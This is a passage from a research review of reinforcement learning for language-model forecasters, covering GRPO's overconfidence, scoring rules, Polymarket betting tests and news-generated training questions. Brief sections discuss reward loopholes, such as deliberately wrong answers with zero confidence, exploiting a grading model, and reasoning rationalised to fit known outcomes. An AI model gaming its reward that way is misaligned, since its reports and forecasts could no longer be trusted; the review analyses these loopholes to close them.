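Only the two versions of GRPO can be compared cleanly, because the division is the sole difference between them. ReMax used twice their learning rate, and DPO made four passes over its data. ReMax had the best Brier score in the runs on 10,000 questions, 0.199, but this may be partly due to these other settings.

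### Zeros, ones and gibberish

The model became overconfident during training, as predicted. With ordinary GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model reasoned that the chance was "almost zero" and answered 0.000. On another question, it reasoned that the probability was 1 unless it was missing something, and still answered 1.

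With modified GRPO, the share of forecasts in the two extreme tenths fell to 7.9%, which may be too low. Most Polymarket questions have prices close to 0 or 1, according to Lightning Rod Labs' *foresight 32b beats frontier llms on live polymarket predictions*, often because the outcome is settled in practice but the market has not yet closed. A good forecaster should give many extreme answers to such questions. The forecasts of exactly 0 for events that could still happen are better evidence of a fault than the 39.3%.

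During training with Modified GRPO, the model's writing began to break down. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a sentence about the American football player Patrick Mahomes, and in other responses it left words unfinished or dropped the middle of a sentence. The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so a garbled response gets the same reward as a clear one with the same forecast. GRPO penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, but the researchers reset that copy to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty slows the drift without limiting how far it can go.

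To address this, they made the reward depend on the text as well. A scorer checks each response for out-of-place foreign text, gibberish, and a missing explanation. The training program subtracts a penalty proportional to the amount of foreign text and gibberish, subtracts a fixed amount if there is no explanation, and can add a bonus for a good one. It also limits the length of the text and can stop a run early. The penalties do not depend on the probability, so they create no incentive to misstate it. The bonus is a bigger departure from outcome-only training because it rewards explanations judged good by something other than the outcome.

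With these guard-rails and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and many that had been near 0 rose. Gibberish became rarer but did not disappear. The researchers changed the data and the guard-rails together, so the effect of the guard-rails alone is unclear.

### Accuracy against o1 and the market

The most accurate version was a model trained with ReMax on all 110,000 questions. Its final prediction for each question was the median of seven forecasts.

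| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (14B) before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Modified GRPO, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training and averaging together improved the Brier score by 0.025, closing about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The remaining gap of 0.039 is highly significant, and no model came close to matching the market.

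The lead over o1 is less secure. It is statistically significant for the seven-forecast version (p < 0.05) but not for modified GRPO, and the researchers don't describe averaging o1's forecasts in the same way. They fairly claim in their abstract that the model can "match or surpass" o1. Matching it was still an achievement for a model they estimate to be 10 to 100 times smaller. But OpenAI has long since replaced o1, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model of this size would do against current ones.

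It is also hard to tell how much the generated questions helped, because the paper reports only the combined effect of adding 100,000 questions and averaging seven forecasts, an improvement from 0.199 to 0.190. Averaging alone usually helps, as it did for Halawi and colleagues.

The differences in calibration also call for caution. Turtel and colleagues computed ECE with ten bins of equal size, about 126 forecasts in each. With so few forecasts per bin, the share of events that happen varies by a few percentage points by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 on this test. The market's 0.043 is not far above that. The trained model's 0.062 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.041 to 0.082, which includes modified GRPO's score and, just barely, the market's. The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing, because the untrained model's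 0.089 lies outside the interval.

### Betting against more accurate traders

A model's forecasts can be less accurate than market prices overall and still contain information that the prices lack. To test for this, Turtel and colleagues simulated a bet of one share on every test question. The simulation bought a "yes" share when the model's probability was above the market price and a "no" share when it was below. Each share cost its current price plus one cent for fees and slippage (the difference between the quoted price and the price a trader gets). A winning share paid one dollar.

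The seven-forecast model made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, a return of 12%. Modified GRPO did about as well, with $54 on $428, while o1 made $39.

If *q* is the true chance and *m* is the price, a "yes" share earns *q* − *m* − 0.01 on average. The model's probability affects this profit only by determining which side the program bets on, so a wildly wrong forecast costs no more than a slightly wrong one that leads to the same bet. The Brier score, by contrast, penalizes the full error.

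Suppose a market prices an event at 0.50 when its true chance is 0.60, and the model forecasts 0.80. The model's forecast is further from the truth than the market's price, but it is correctly above that price, so the bet earns 9 cents on average after a one-cent cost. On a second question, the true chance is 0.30, the market prices it at exactly that, and the model forecasts 0.50. This bet loses only the one-cent cost on average. Over the two questions, the model's expected Brier score is 0.035 worse than the market's, but it earns an average of 4 cents per bet. These figures are close to the Brier gap of 0.039 and average profit of 4.1 cents in the actual test.

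Other tests have also found that more accurate models don't always earn more. In *Automated Oracle*, accelxr reports that some models with mediocre accuracy earned strong returns by backing sports upsets on Prophet Arena, a benchmark with simulated bets against live markets.

Turtel and colleagues' model made its profit almost entirely on questions that the market priced between 40 and 60%. On those questions, its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (confidence interval 8.0 to 15.7) and returned about 20%. The model did no better than chance where the market was confident. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system also did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure.

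Luck is unlikely to explain the whole profit. If the market prices had been exactly right, the bets would have lost an average of about $13 to costs, with a standard deviation of at most about $17 if the questions were independent. The $52 profit is well outside that range. But luck could explain the $13 difference between the model and o1. If the two bet on opposite sides of only a fifth of the questions, chance alone would typically shift the difference by around $15.

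### What the bets leave out

A single share is too small a bet to affect the price. A buyer who wanted a thousand might have to pay more for each additional share, and in a thinly traded market there might be no sellers near the last quoted price. The simulation excluded only questions with no trading. Lightning Rod Labs says that prices are less accurate where trading is light, so some of the apparent pricing mistakes may have been in markets with too little trading for anyone to make much money from them.

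The assumed cost of one cent per share is also low. The average profit after that cost was 4.1 cents per share, so a cost of about five cents would have eliminated the profit. The simulation let the model trade at the price from the moment its information ended, without allowing time for searching or reasoning. *PolyGnosis 2.0* (2026), on a system of language-model agents for analysing Polymarket, warns that a delay in placing a trade can quickly remove the opportunity.

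*The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, lists requirements for a credible trading test, including conservative estimates of costs and of the trader's effect on prices, an analysis of how much money a strategy can handle, tests under different market conditions, and measures of the worst losses along the way. One-share bets on a single set of questions meet almost none of these requirements. The 12% is also not an annual return, because it doesn't account for how long each bet ties up the money.

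Turtel and colleagues also report a more selective version of the strategy, which bets only when the model differs from the market by more than the model's ECE. This version kept nearly all the profit and avoided the bets that tended to lose. A real trader would need to know the ECE in advance, but the researchers do not say whether they measured it on separate questions.

The researchers do not present the simulation as an estimate of real financial returns. They note that financial markets work differently and are many thousands of times larger. They recommend using their model to aid human judgment.

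### A test on open questions

The comparison with the market has a further weakness, which Lightning Rod Labs acknowledged after the first version of the paper. If some headlines contain news from after the forecast date, they help every model that receives them, so the ranking among models is still reasonably fair. The market price doesn't benefit from this leaked information, so even a few such headlines would make the model seem better informed than the traders.

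All four models made money in the simulation, including the original DeepSeek model, which had no forecasting training. This may mean that Polymarket's prices were easy to beat for anyone who read the headlines, or that the test was too generous.

On July 25, 2025, the company had several models forecast 251 Polymarket questions, then waited a month for the answers, so leakage was impossible. The questions had at least $1,000 of trading and prices between 5 and 95%. The company entered a newer model, Foresight-32B, which it had trained from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on fewer than 10,000 examples.

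Before training, Qwen3 had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Foresight-32B scored 0.199, the best of the models, and the market scored 0.170. The model's ECE fell from 19.2% to 6.0% after training. These results support the central claim that training on outcomes makes a small model a much better forecaster, although Foresight-32B is a different model from the 14-billion-parameter one and the company ran the test itself. The trading results were less encouraging, since only Foresight-32B and OpenAI's o3 made a profit under the selective betting rule. The untrained Qwen3 was among the models that did not. The earlier simulation used the same rule on different questions, so leakage is only one possible reason for the change.

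The company's marketing is less accurate than its research. Lightning Rod Labs' *Prediction Market Forecasting*, a sales page, states that frontier models lost money in the live test, but o3 made a profit. It also claims that the forecaster's calibration error is 69% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5, but the page's own figures, 6.0% and 16.1%, give a reduction of 63%. The 69% is the improvement over the untrained Qwen3.

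## How the choice of reward changes the forecaster

With the same Brier reward, Lightning Rod Labs' 14-billion-parameter model gave far more extreme forecasts when trained with ordinary GRPO than with the version that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. A proper score therefore does not guarantee calibrated forecasts, because the training program alters the score before using it. Even without that alteration, different proper scores produce somewhat different forecasters.

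### Dividing by the spread

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.8 and a model forecasts 0.8 and 0.9 equally often. The training program samples one rollout with each forecast and scores both with the negative Brier score. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each score (mean-centring). Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Advantage of the 0.9 forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected value |
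|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring alone | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| Mean-centring and division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

When an event has a 0.8 probability, mean-centring alone rightly discourages a forecast of 0.9, but also dividing by the standard deviation encourages it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, division preserves only which rollout got the higher reward. A forecast of 0.9 comes closer to the outcome than 0.8 four times in five, and a forecast of 0.99 would do so just as often.

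Larger groups preserve some information about the size of the errors, but the distortion remains, because the program divides by one number when the event happens and by another when it does not. Write *q* for the true chance, σ₁ for the spread of rewards when the event happens and σ₀ for the spread when it does not. In a large group, the average update pushes the model towards a shifted target instead of *q*:

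shifted target = (*q*/σ₁) / (*q*/σ₁ + (1 − *q*)/σ₀)

In the example σ₁ is 0.015 and σ₀ is 0.085, so the target is about 0.96 instead of 0.8.

The target also moves as the model does. If the forecasts lie close together around a value *m*, a small change in the forecast alters the Brier reward in proportion to 1 − *m* when the event happens and to *m* when it does not. The ratio σ₀/σ₁ is then about *m*/(1 − *m*), and the formula reduces to a simple rule about odds:

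shifted odds = true odds × odds the model currently gives

When the true chance is 0.8, a model that forecasts 0.5 gives odds of 1, so its target is not distorted. Once the forecast reaches 0.8, or odds of 4, the target has odds of 16, a probability of 0.94. Once the forecast reaches 0.94, the target is above 0.98. Unless the true chance is exactly one half, the forecast has no stable value between 0 and 1.

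Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same feedback loop by simulating groups of 1,000 forecasts of an event with a true chance of 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards did little harm when the forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99. When the forecasts clustered around 0.7, the division overstated the advantage of more confident forecasts, and it overstated that advantage further when the forecasts were already overconfident.

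The proof compares each method's expected advantage with the true advantage. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage is (*G* − 1)/*G* times the true one, where *G* is the number of rollouts. With four rollouts, the updates are therefore three quarters of the ideal size but point in the right direction. With division, the "happens" and "does not happen" terms are weighted differently, by approximately 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀ for large groups, so the score is no longer proper.

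### Simulated questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on simulated questions, whose true probabilities they knew. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a random rate of "yes". Their model was a table of adjustable numbers that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category, and its reward was the log score.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real experiments in which biologists lowered the activity of a gene in human cells. The model estimated the probability that lowering the gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The test used genes absent from the training data.

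Both experiments also included RLOO and PPO, which do not divide by the spread. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, and PPO subtracts a second network's estimate of the expected reward.

| Method | ECE, simulation | AUC-ROC, simulation | ECE, genes | AUC-ROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
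| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, ordinary GRPO gave the highest available probability to every category with a true rate above one half and the lowest to every category below it, as the odds rule predicts. This also made ranking worse, because categories with true rates of 60% and 95% both got 0.99. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, was about the same for all four methods, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

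The researchers also ruled out clipping as a cause. GRPO and PPO both clip their updates to limit how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. Changing the clipping limit in the simulation made almost no difference.

The gene experiment probably overstates how overconfident ordinary GRPO would make a careful developer's model. For the three other methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version of the model with the best validation reward. They took the ordinary GRPO model from the same late point in training to see where it would end up, even though its validation reward had begun falling early. Stopping earlier might have avoided some of the overconfidence.

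### Questions with several outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. AlphaBet is a forecasting agent that searches for its own evidence. Let *q*(*k*) be the chance of outcome *k* given that evidence, and σ(*k*) the spread of rewards across rollouts if outcome *k* occurs. With division, and in a large group, the target becomes

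*q̃*(*k*) = [*q*(*k*)/(σ(*k*) + ε)] / Σ*ⱼ* [*q*(*j*)/(σ(*j*) + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if the spread is the same for every outcome.

With more than two outcomes, the shifted target can cause errors other than overconfidence. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Half the rollouts forecast 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and the other half forecast 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36. The rollouts disagree most about the first outcome, so the spread of Brier rewards is 0.10 if that outcome occurs and 0.05 if another does. The shifted target is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which gives the second outcome the highest probability. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is always at least as sharp as the true probabilities when likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise, it can be flatter or, as in this example, favour the wrong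 outcome.

They also give a more intuitive argument. All the rollouts in a group share one outcome. If a developer multiplied every reward by ten whenever the first outcome occurred, the spread of rewards within the group would also grow tenfold, and dividing by it would cancel the change. Yet the altered score is no longer proper, since a model could raise its expected reward by overstating the chance of the first outcome. Ignoring ε, ordinary GRPO makes exactly the same updates with either score.

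The proof assumes fixed evidence, but the actual agent runs different searches and reads different articles in each rollout on a question, so the formula describes a tendency rather than the exact course of training. Ye and colleagues therefore trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter open model, with and without division under two rewards, and scored 3,188 test forecasts from each version. The Brier scores are summed over several outcomes and have a maximum of 2.

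| Reward | Division by spread | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Division worsened both scores under both rewards. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.731 before training, so training with division appears to have made it worse. Under the Brier reward, part of the gap in Brier score between the runs with and without division came from invalid answers, which received the worst possible score. Excluding them shrinks the gap from 0.090 to roughly 0.04. Under the log reward, invalid answers were equally rare with and without division, and nearly all of the 0.092 gap comes from the probabilities.

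Accuracy did not differ significantly on the forecasts valid in both versions. Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into reliability, which measures calibration, and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Most of the damage was to reliability, and overconfidence caused it in these runs.

Some evidence also comes from training unrelated to forecasting. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* studies rewards for giving varied answers. By its calculations, division moves the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and trained nine-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predicted points. However, the shift varied irregularly with group size, and division changed the results only slightly on a set of opinion-survey questions.

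### Why proper scores teach differently

Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would also hide most of the differences between scoring rules, which can be compared when this step is left out. With two rollouts, every proper score for a yes-or-no question would give the same advantages after division, +1 to the forecast closer to the outcome and −1 to the other.

A weight function, *w*(*p*), describes how sensitive a proper score is at each probability. Raising a forecast slightly from *p* increases the reward at a rate of (1 − *p*)*w*(*p*) if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of *p* *w*(*p*) if it does not. On average, the reward changes at the rate

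*q*(1 − *p*)*w*(*p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* *w*(*p*) = *w*(*p*)(*q* − *p*).

This is positive when the forecast is too low, negative when it is too high and zero when it is right. The weight affects how strongly training corrects an error, but not which forecast is best.

Turtel and colleagues compared five such rules on the collection that includes the Russia–Ukraine ceasefire question. They used the Brier, log and spherical scores, and two members of the beta family, whose weights follow bell-like curves over the probability range. The table shows each rule's sensitivity at three probabilities, relative to its own sensitivity at 0.5.

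| Rule | At 0.05 | At 0.2 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 10.7 | 0.003 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A model might forecast 0.15 for an event with a true chance of 0.05, and 0.6 for one with a true chance of 0.5. Each error adds 0.01 to the average penalty under the Brier score. Under the log score, the first adds about 0.051 and the second 0.020. Under Beta(8,8), the first adds almost nothing, so training barely corrects it.

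These differences would disappear with unlimited data and a model that could fit every question. In practice, training makes a limited number of updates to weights that the model uses for all questions, so correcting one forecast may worsen another. The scoring rule then determines which errors training reduces first.

### Five trained versions of one model

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions for 200 steps, slightly less than one pass through the data. Each step used 32 questions, with eight rollouts per question. They used GRPO without division and dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it would have made the best forecast a compromise between scoring well and resembling that model. Each version then forecast each of the 965 test questions five times.

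| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC-ROC | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (base model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |

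All five rewards improved the Brier score. The Brier reward improved it by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.031. Beta(8,8) helped least and hardly improved calibration. This is expected, because it nearly ignores errors far from 50% and most events in the data don't happen.

The model trained with the Brier reward had the best Brier score and the one trained with the log reward had the best log score, but the gap of 0.0005 between them in Brier score is far too small to matter. When the researchers trained three new versions with each reward, changing only the random seed, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and average AUC-ROC was identical. The log-trained models also had the better average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst of them was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model.

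The choice between these two rewards therefore matters much less than whether to train at all, and less than whether to combine forecasts. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the base model's score from 0.1861 to 0.1788 without any training.

### Bias, information and noise

Two models can reach the same Brier score by making different kinds of errors. The bias–information–noise (BIN) decomposition, which two of the study's authors, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, helped develop, separates three components of accuracy. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation between forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the rest.

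A model is biased if it adds ten percentage points to every forecast, and noisy if it gives a probability of 0.3 and then 0.6 from the same articles. Its forecasts contain information if it gives higher probabilities to ceasefires whose terms both sides have accepted, and those ceasefires happen more often.

Turtel and colleagues estimated the three parts by fitting a statistical model in which hidden, normally distributed variables underlie both the outcomes and the forecasts. The table shows how much each part improved the expected Brier score, as a percentage of the base model's score. A negative number means the forecaster got worse in that respect.

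| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

The totals depend on the statistical model and differ from the observed improvements by one or two percentage points. The contrast between the Brier and log rewards is more stable than the order of their scores. In the runs with three seeds, the Brier-trained models again had more information and the log-trained models had less noise. More information improves the ranking of events and more noise worsens it, which would explain how the two sets of models could have the same AUC-ROC.

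Turtel and colleagues suggest that a model with little bias but more noise may suit users who can average many forecasts, while a steadier model may suit those who act on a single forecast. More information in the forecasts may be especially valuable to users who rank or prioritise events. Taking the median of five forecasts helped the noisier Brier-trained model slightly more than the log-trained one, improving their Brier scores by 0.0038 and 0.0026 respectively.

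More than half of every model's net gain came from reducing bias. The base model had apparently forecast too high, since trained models gave more low probabilities and only 28.5% of the test events happened. A much simpler program might correct such a bias by adjusting the model's forecasts afterwards. Xu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may get credit for fixing such a bias, and they call for comparisons with an external calibrator that uses the same data and computing power. Turtel and colleagues did not include this comparison. The gains in information, which improved the Brier score by roughly 0.002 to 0.007, are better evidence that the models learned to use the news.

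Even those gains may not come directly from the scoring rule. The models trained with the Brier and Beta(8,8) rewards gained the most information, but they also wrote the longest responses. Longer reasoning may have helped them use the articles, and the experiment did not control for length. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one, so the five versions also used different amounts of compute. Only the Brier and log rewards had more than one seed, and all five shared a learning rate that might have suited some rules better than others. The study covers one base model and one set of questions, so it gives little reason to prefer one of the leading rules in general.

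### Adding a reward for correctness

A yes-or-no question specifies the event whose probability the model must give. If the model has to name the answer itself, such as the winner of an election, and the Brier score is the only reward, it could get a perfect score by naming someone who is certain to lose and stating zero confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

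reward = *c* − (*u* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *u* is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when *u* = *p*, where it equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability as its confidence.

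The log score does not work the same way, because its penalty has no limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. When an answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct, the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 general-knowledge questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, and they sometimes removed the relevant ones. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Adding a Brier term to the reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier term.

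A separate model trained to judge whether the answers were correct did nearly as well on the original task, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.21, but this approach requires running two models. These questions also had known answers, so the model was uncertain because it lacked information, whereas in forecasting the outcome itself may still be undecided.

OpenForecaster, a method for training on questions written from news articles, uses a similar reward. The model gives one answer and its confidence in that answer. In Ye and colleagues' version, the reward amounts to 2*c* − (*u* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the confidence. A correct answer therefore counts twice as much as in Damani and colleagues' formula. Training GLM-4.5-Air with this version improved its Brier score on one benchmark from 0.612 to 0.583 but worsened it on another, Forecast-Dojo,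 from 0.731 to 0.765.

The Forecast-Dojo result does not isolate the effect of the reward. Its questions had about eight possible outcomes on average, and Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability equally among the outcomes the model had not named, so a forecast could not show two strong candidates even when that was correct. The model had also trained on fixed articles but had to search for information in the test.

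### Reasoning that fits the outcome

None of these scores measures the quality of the argument behind a forecast. If a ceasefire is signed, training reinforces the rollouts that assigned it the highest probabilities, along with whatever reasoning they contain.

Xu and colleagues worry that a model trained this way learns to rationalise, producing arguments that fit the known outcome instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. They call this a possible form of leakage, because training updates carry information about the outcome into the model's reasoning even when the model is given no later articles. They report no experiment showing that this happens.

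All five of Turtel and colleagues' models gained some information on questions outside the training set. This counts against the strongest version of the worry, because an argument that merely fits a past ceasefire does not help to predict the next election. But better scores on new questions do not show that the written reasons produced the forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec have the same reservation about their gene model, whose predictions are well calibrated but do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty.

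Changing the reward for the reasoning may not help much. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared two such rewards, one a proper score and the other based on a single sampled answer, on ChaosNLI, a set of language questions on which human annotators disagree. The distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' answers was 0.0649 with the proper score and 0.0628 with the sampled answer, with no robust difference across three seeds. The task involves no future events, so this is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

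Another proposal is to group similar situations and reward the model for matching the share in which the event happened, instead of scoring each forecast against a single outcome. If six of ten comparable negotiations produced an agreement, a forecast of 0.6 would earn the best reward on each of them. This removes much of the luck from the reward, but Xu and colleagues point out that small groups still give noisy frequencies. Larger groups require looser standards of similarity, which can hide the details that made one negotiation more likely to succeed than another.

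## Training questions generated from the news

A model needs many questions to learn from because each outcome depends partly on luck, and forecasting platforms supply too few. Newspapers report far more events than people write questions about, and a language model can turn these reports into questions. If an event has already happened, the answer is available immediately, but the training program must use temporal masking, which means hiding from the forecaster any news published after the forecast date.

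Some researchers have a model write questions from articles published before the outcome, while others start from the article that reports the outcome. The second approach produces more questions, but they are more likely to reveal their own answers.

### Questions written before the outcome

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used earlier articles and gave two models different information. The predictor, the model being trained, sees the question and the news up to a cutoff date. The resolver, a separate model that stays fixed during training, reads later news and records whether the event happened. It does not see the predictor's forecasts or judge its reasoning. Turtel and colleagues later used the same procedure to build the collection containing the Russia–Ukraine ceasefire question.

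*Future-as-Label* froze a collection of English-language news at each cutoff and generated yes-or-no questions from that news alone. It excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resolve the questions and discarded any that the model could not settle with high confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, using the log score as the reward. Training took 160 steps of 32 questions, so the model saw each question once. They tested it on 500 more generated questions and 293 Metaculus questions, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. They compared it with the untrained model, the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model, and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

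| Forecaster | Brier score, generated | ECE, generated | Brier score, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training improved the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated ones. Taking the median of seven forecasts helped little or not at all, so the improvement did not come only from less variable forecasts.

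However, the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time. A forecaster who knew only how often such questions resolve to "yes" would also have beaten it. The paper does not give that rate for the generated test set, but on the test set from the group's later collection, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.204. If the earlier set was similar, the trained model's 0.198 is only slightly better than that. Much of what the model learned may have been that most proposed events do not happen.

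The Metaculus result is stronger evidence of skill. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to "yes". At that rate, forecasting 30% on every question would score 0.21. The trained model did better, scoring 0.179.

### From a Forbes article to a training item

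In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated training questions from news articles that contain the answers. Their model, OpenForecaster-8B, gives a short free-form answer, usually a name or a place, and the probability that this answer is correct. On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning still gives the right answer about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. A model is much less likely to be right by luck when it has to name the next prime minister of Ukraine.

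The researchers collected 248,321 articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied about three quarters of them, and the rest came from the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN. One Forbes article led to a question about state laws that require public schools to display the Ten Commandments.

DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, drafts up to three questions from each article. Each answer must be one to three words long and appear in the article. In one example, the question is which state will be first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms by 2025. It comes with a line of background about several US states advancing measures on religion in schools. Under the resolution criteria, the answer is the first state to enact the requirement by December 31, 2025. The stored answer is Louisiana.

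Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, then checks whether the article settles the question beyond doubt, whether the wording is forward-looking, and whether only one answer could be correct. If several drafts from one article pass, the model keeps the one that matters to the most people. It also looks for the answer in the background and the criteria and replaces it with a generic phrase, as it would have done if the background had mentioned lawmakers in Louisiana. Finally, a program discards any question whose text still contains the exact answer.

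The question resolves on the date DeepSeek-V3 proposed or the date the article appeared, whichever is earlier. If Forbes had published this article on June 20, 2024, the question would resolve that day, and the forecaster could read only news from before May 20. A search program retrieves up to five relevant passages from a million saved articles. The finished item consists of the question, its background and criteria, the passages, and the hidden answer.

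| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drafts from DeepSeek-V3 | 744,963 |
| Valid according to the second model | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer removed from the text | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answer types, such as numbers, removed | 62,279 |
| Resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

Before the removal step, over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on the same number of questions with the answers removed improved its forecasts, and training on only 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more. Generating the training set cost about $2,200, so other researchers could afford to repeat the process with recent news for a newer model.

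Some of the finished questions still have faults. Of the five that the researchers print in shortened form, three ask for the host country of the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, the host of the G20 summit that same month, and the release month of a Marvel film that came out in July 2025. All three events came after the last training article, so the articles can only have reported plans. The researchers removed questions like these from their test set by hand. A fourth question asks which country will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana Transfer Scheme, whose name contains the answer, Botswana, though the full question may give less away.

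### Rewarding an answer and a confidence

During training, the model makes eight attempts at each question. A small model, Qwen3-4B, checks whether each answer means the same as the stored one, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton". For the tests, the researchers used a different judge, Llama-4-Scout, in case the forecaster had learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes. The two judges gave the same grade on about 97% of answers, and the researchers agreed with the judges' grading in more than 95% of the cases they checked by hand.

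If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

1 + [1 − (1 − *q*)²] for a correct answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one.

In the Ten Commandments example, answering "Louisiana" with 40% confidence scores 1.64, "Texas" with 30% confidence scores −0.09, and "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0.

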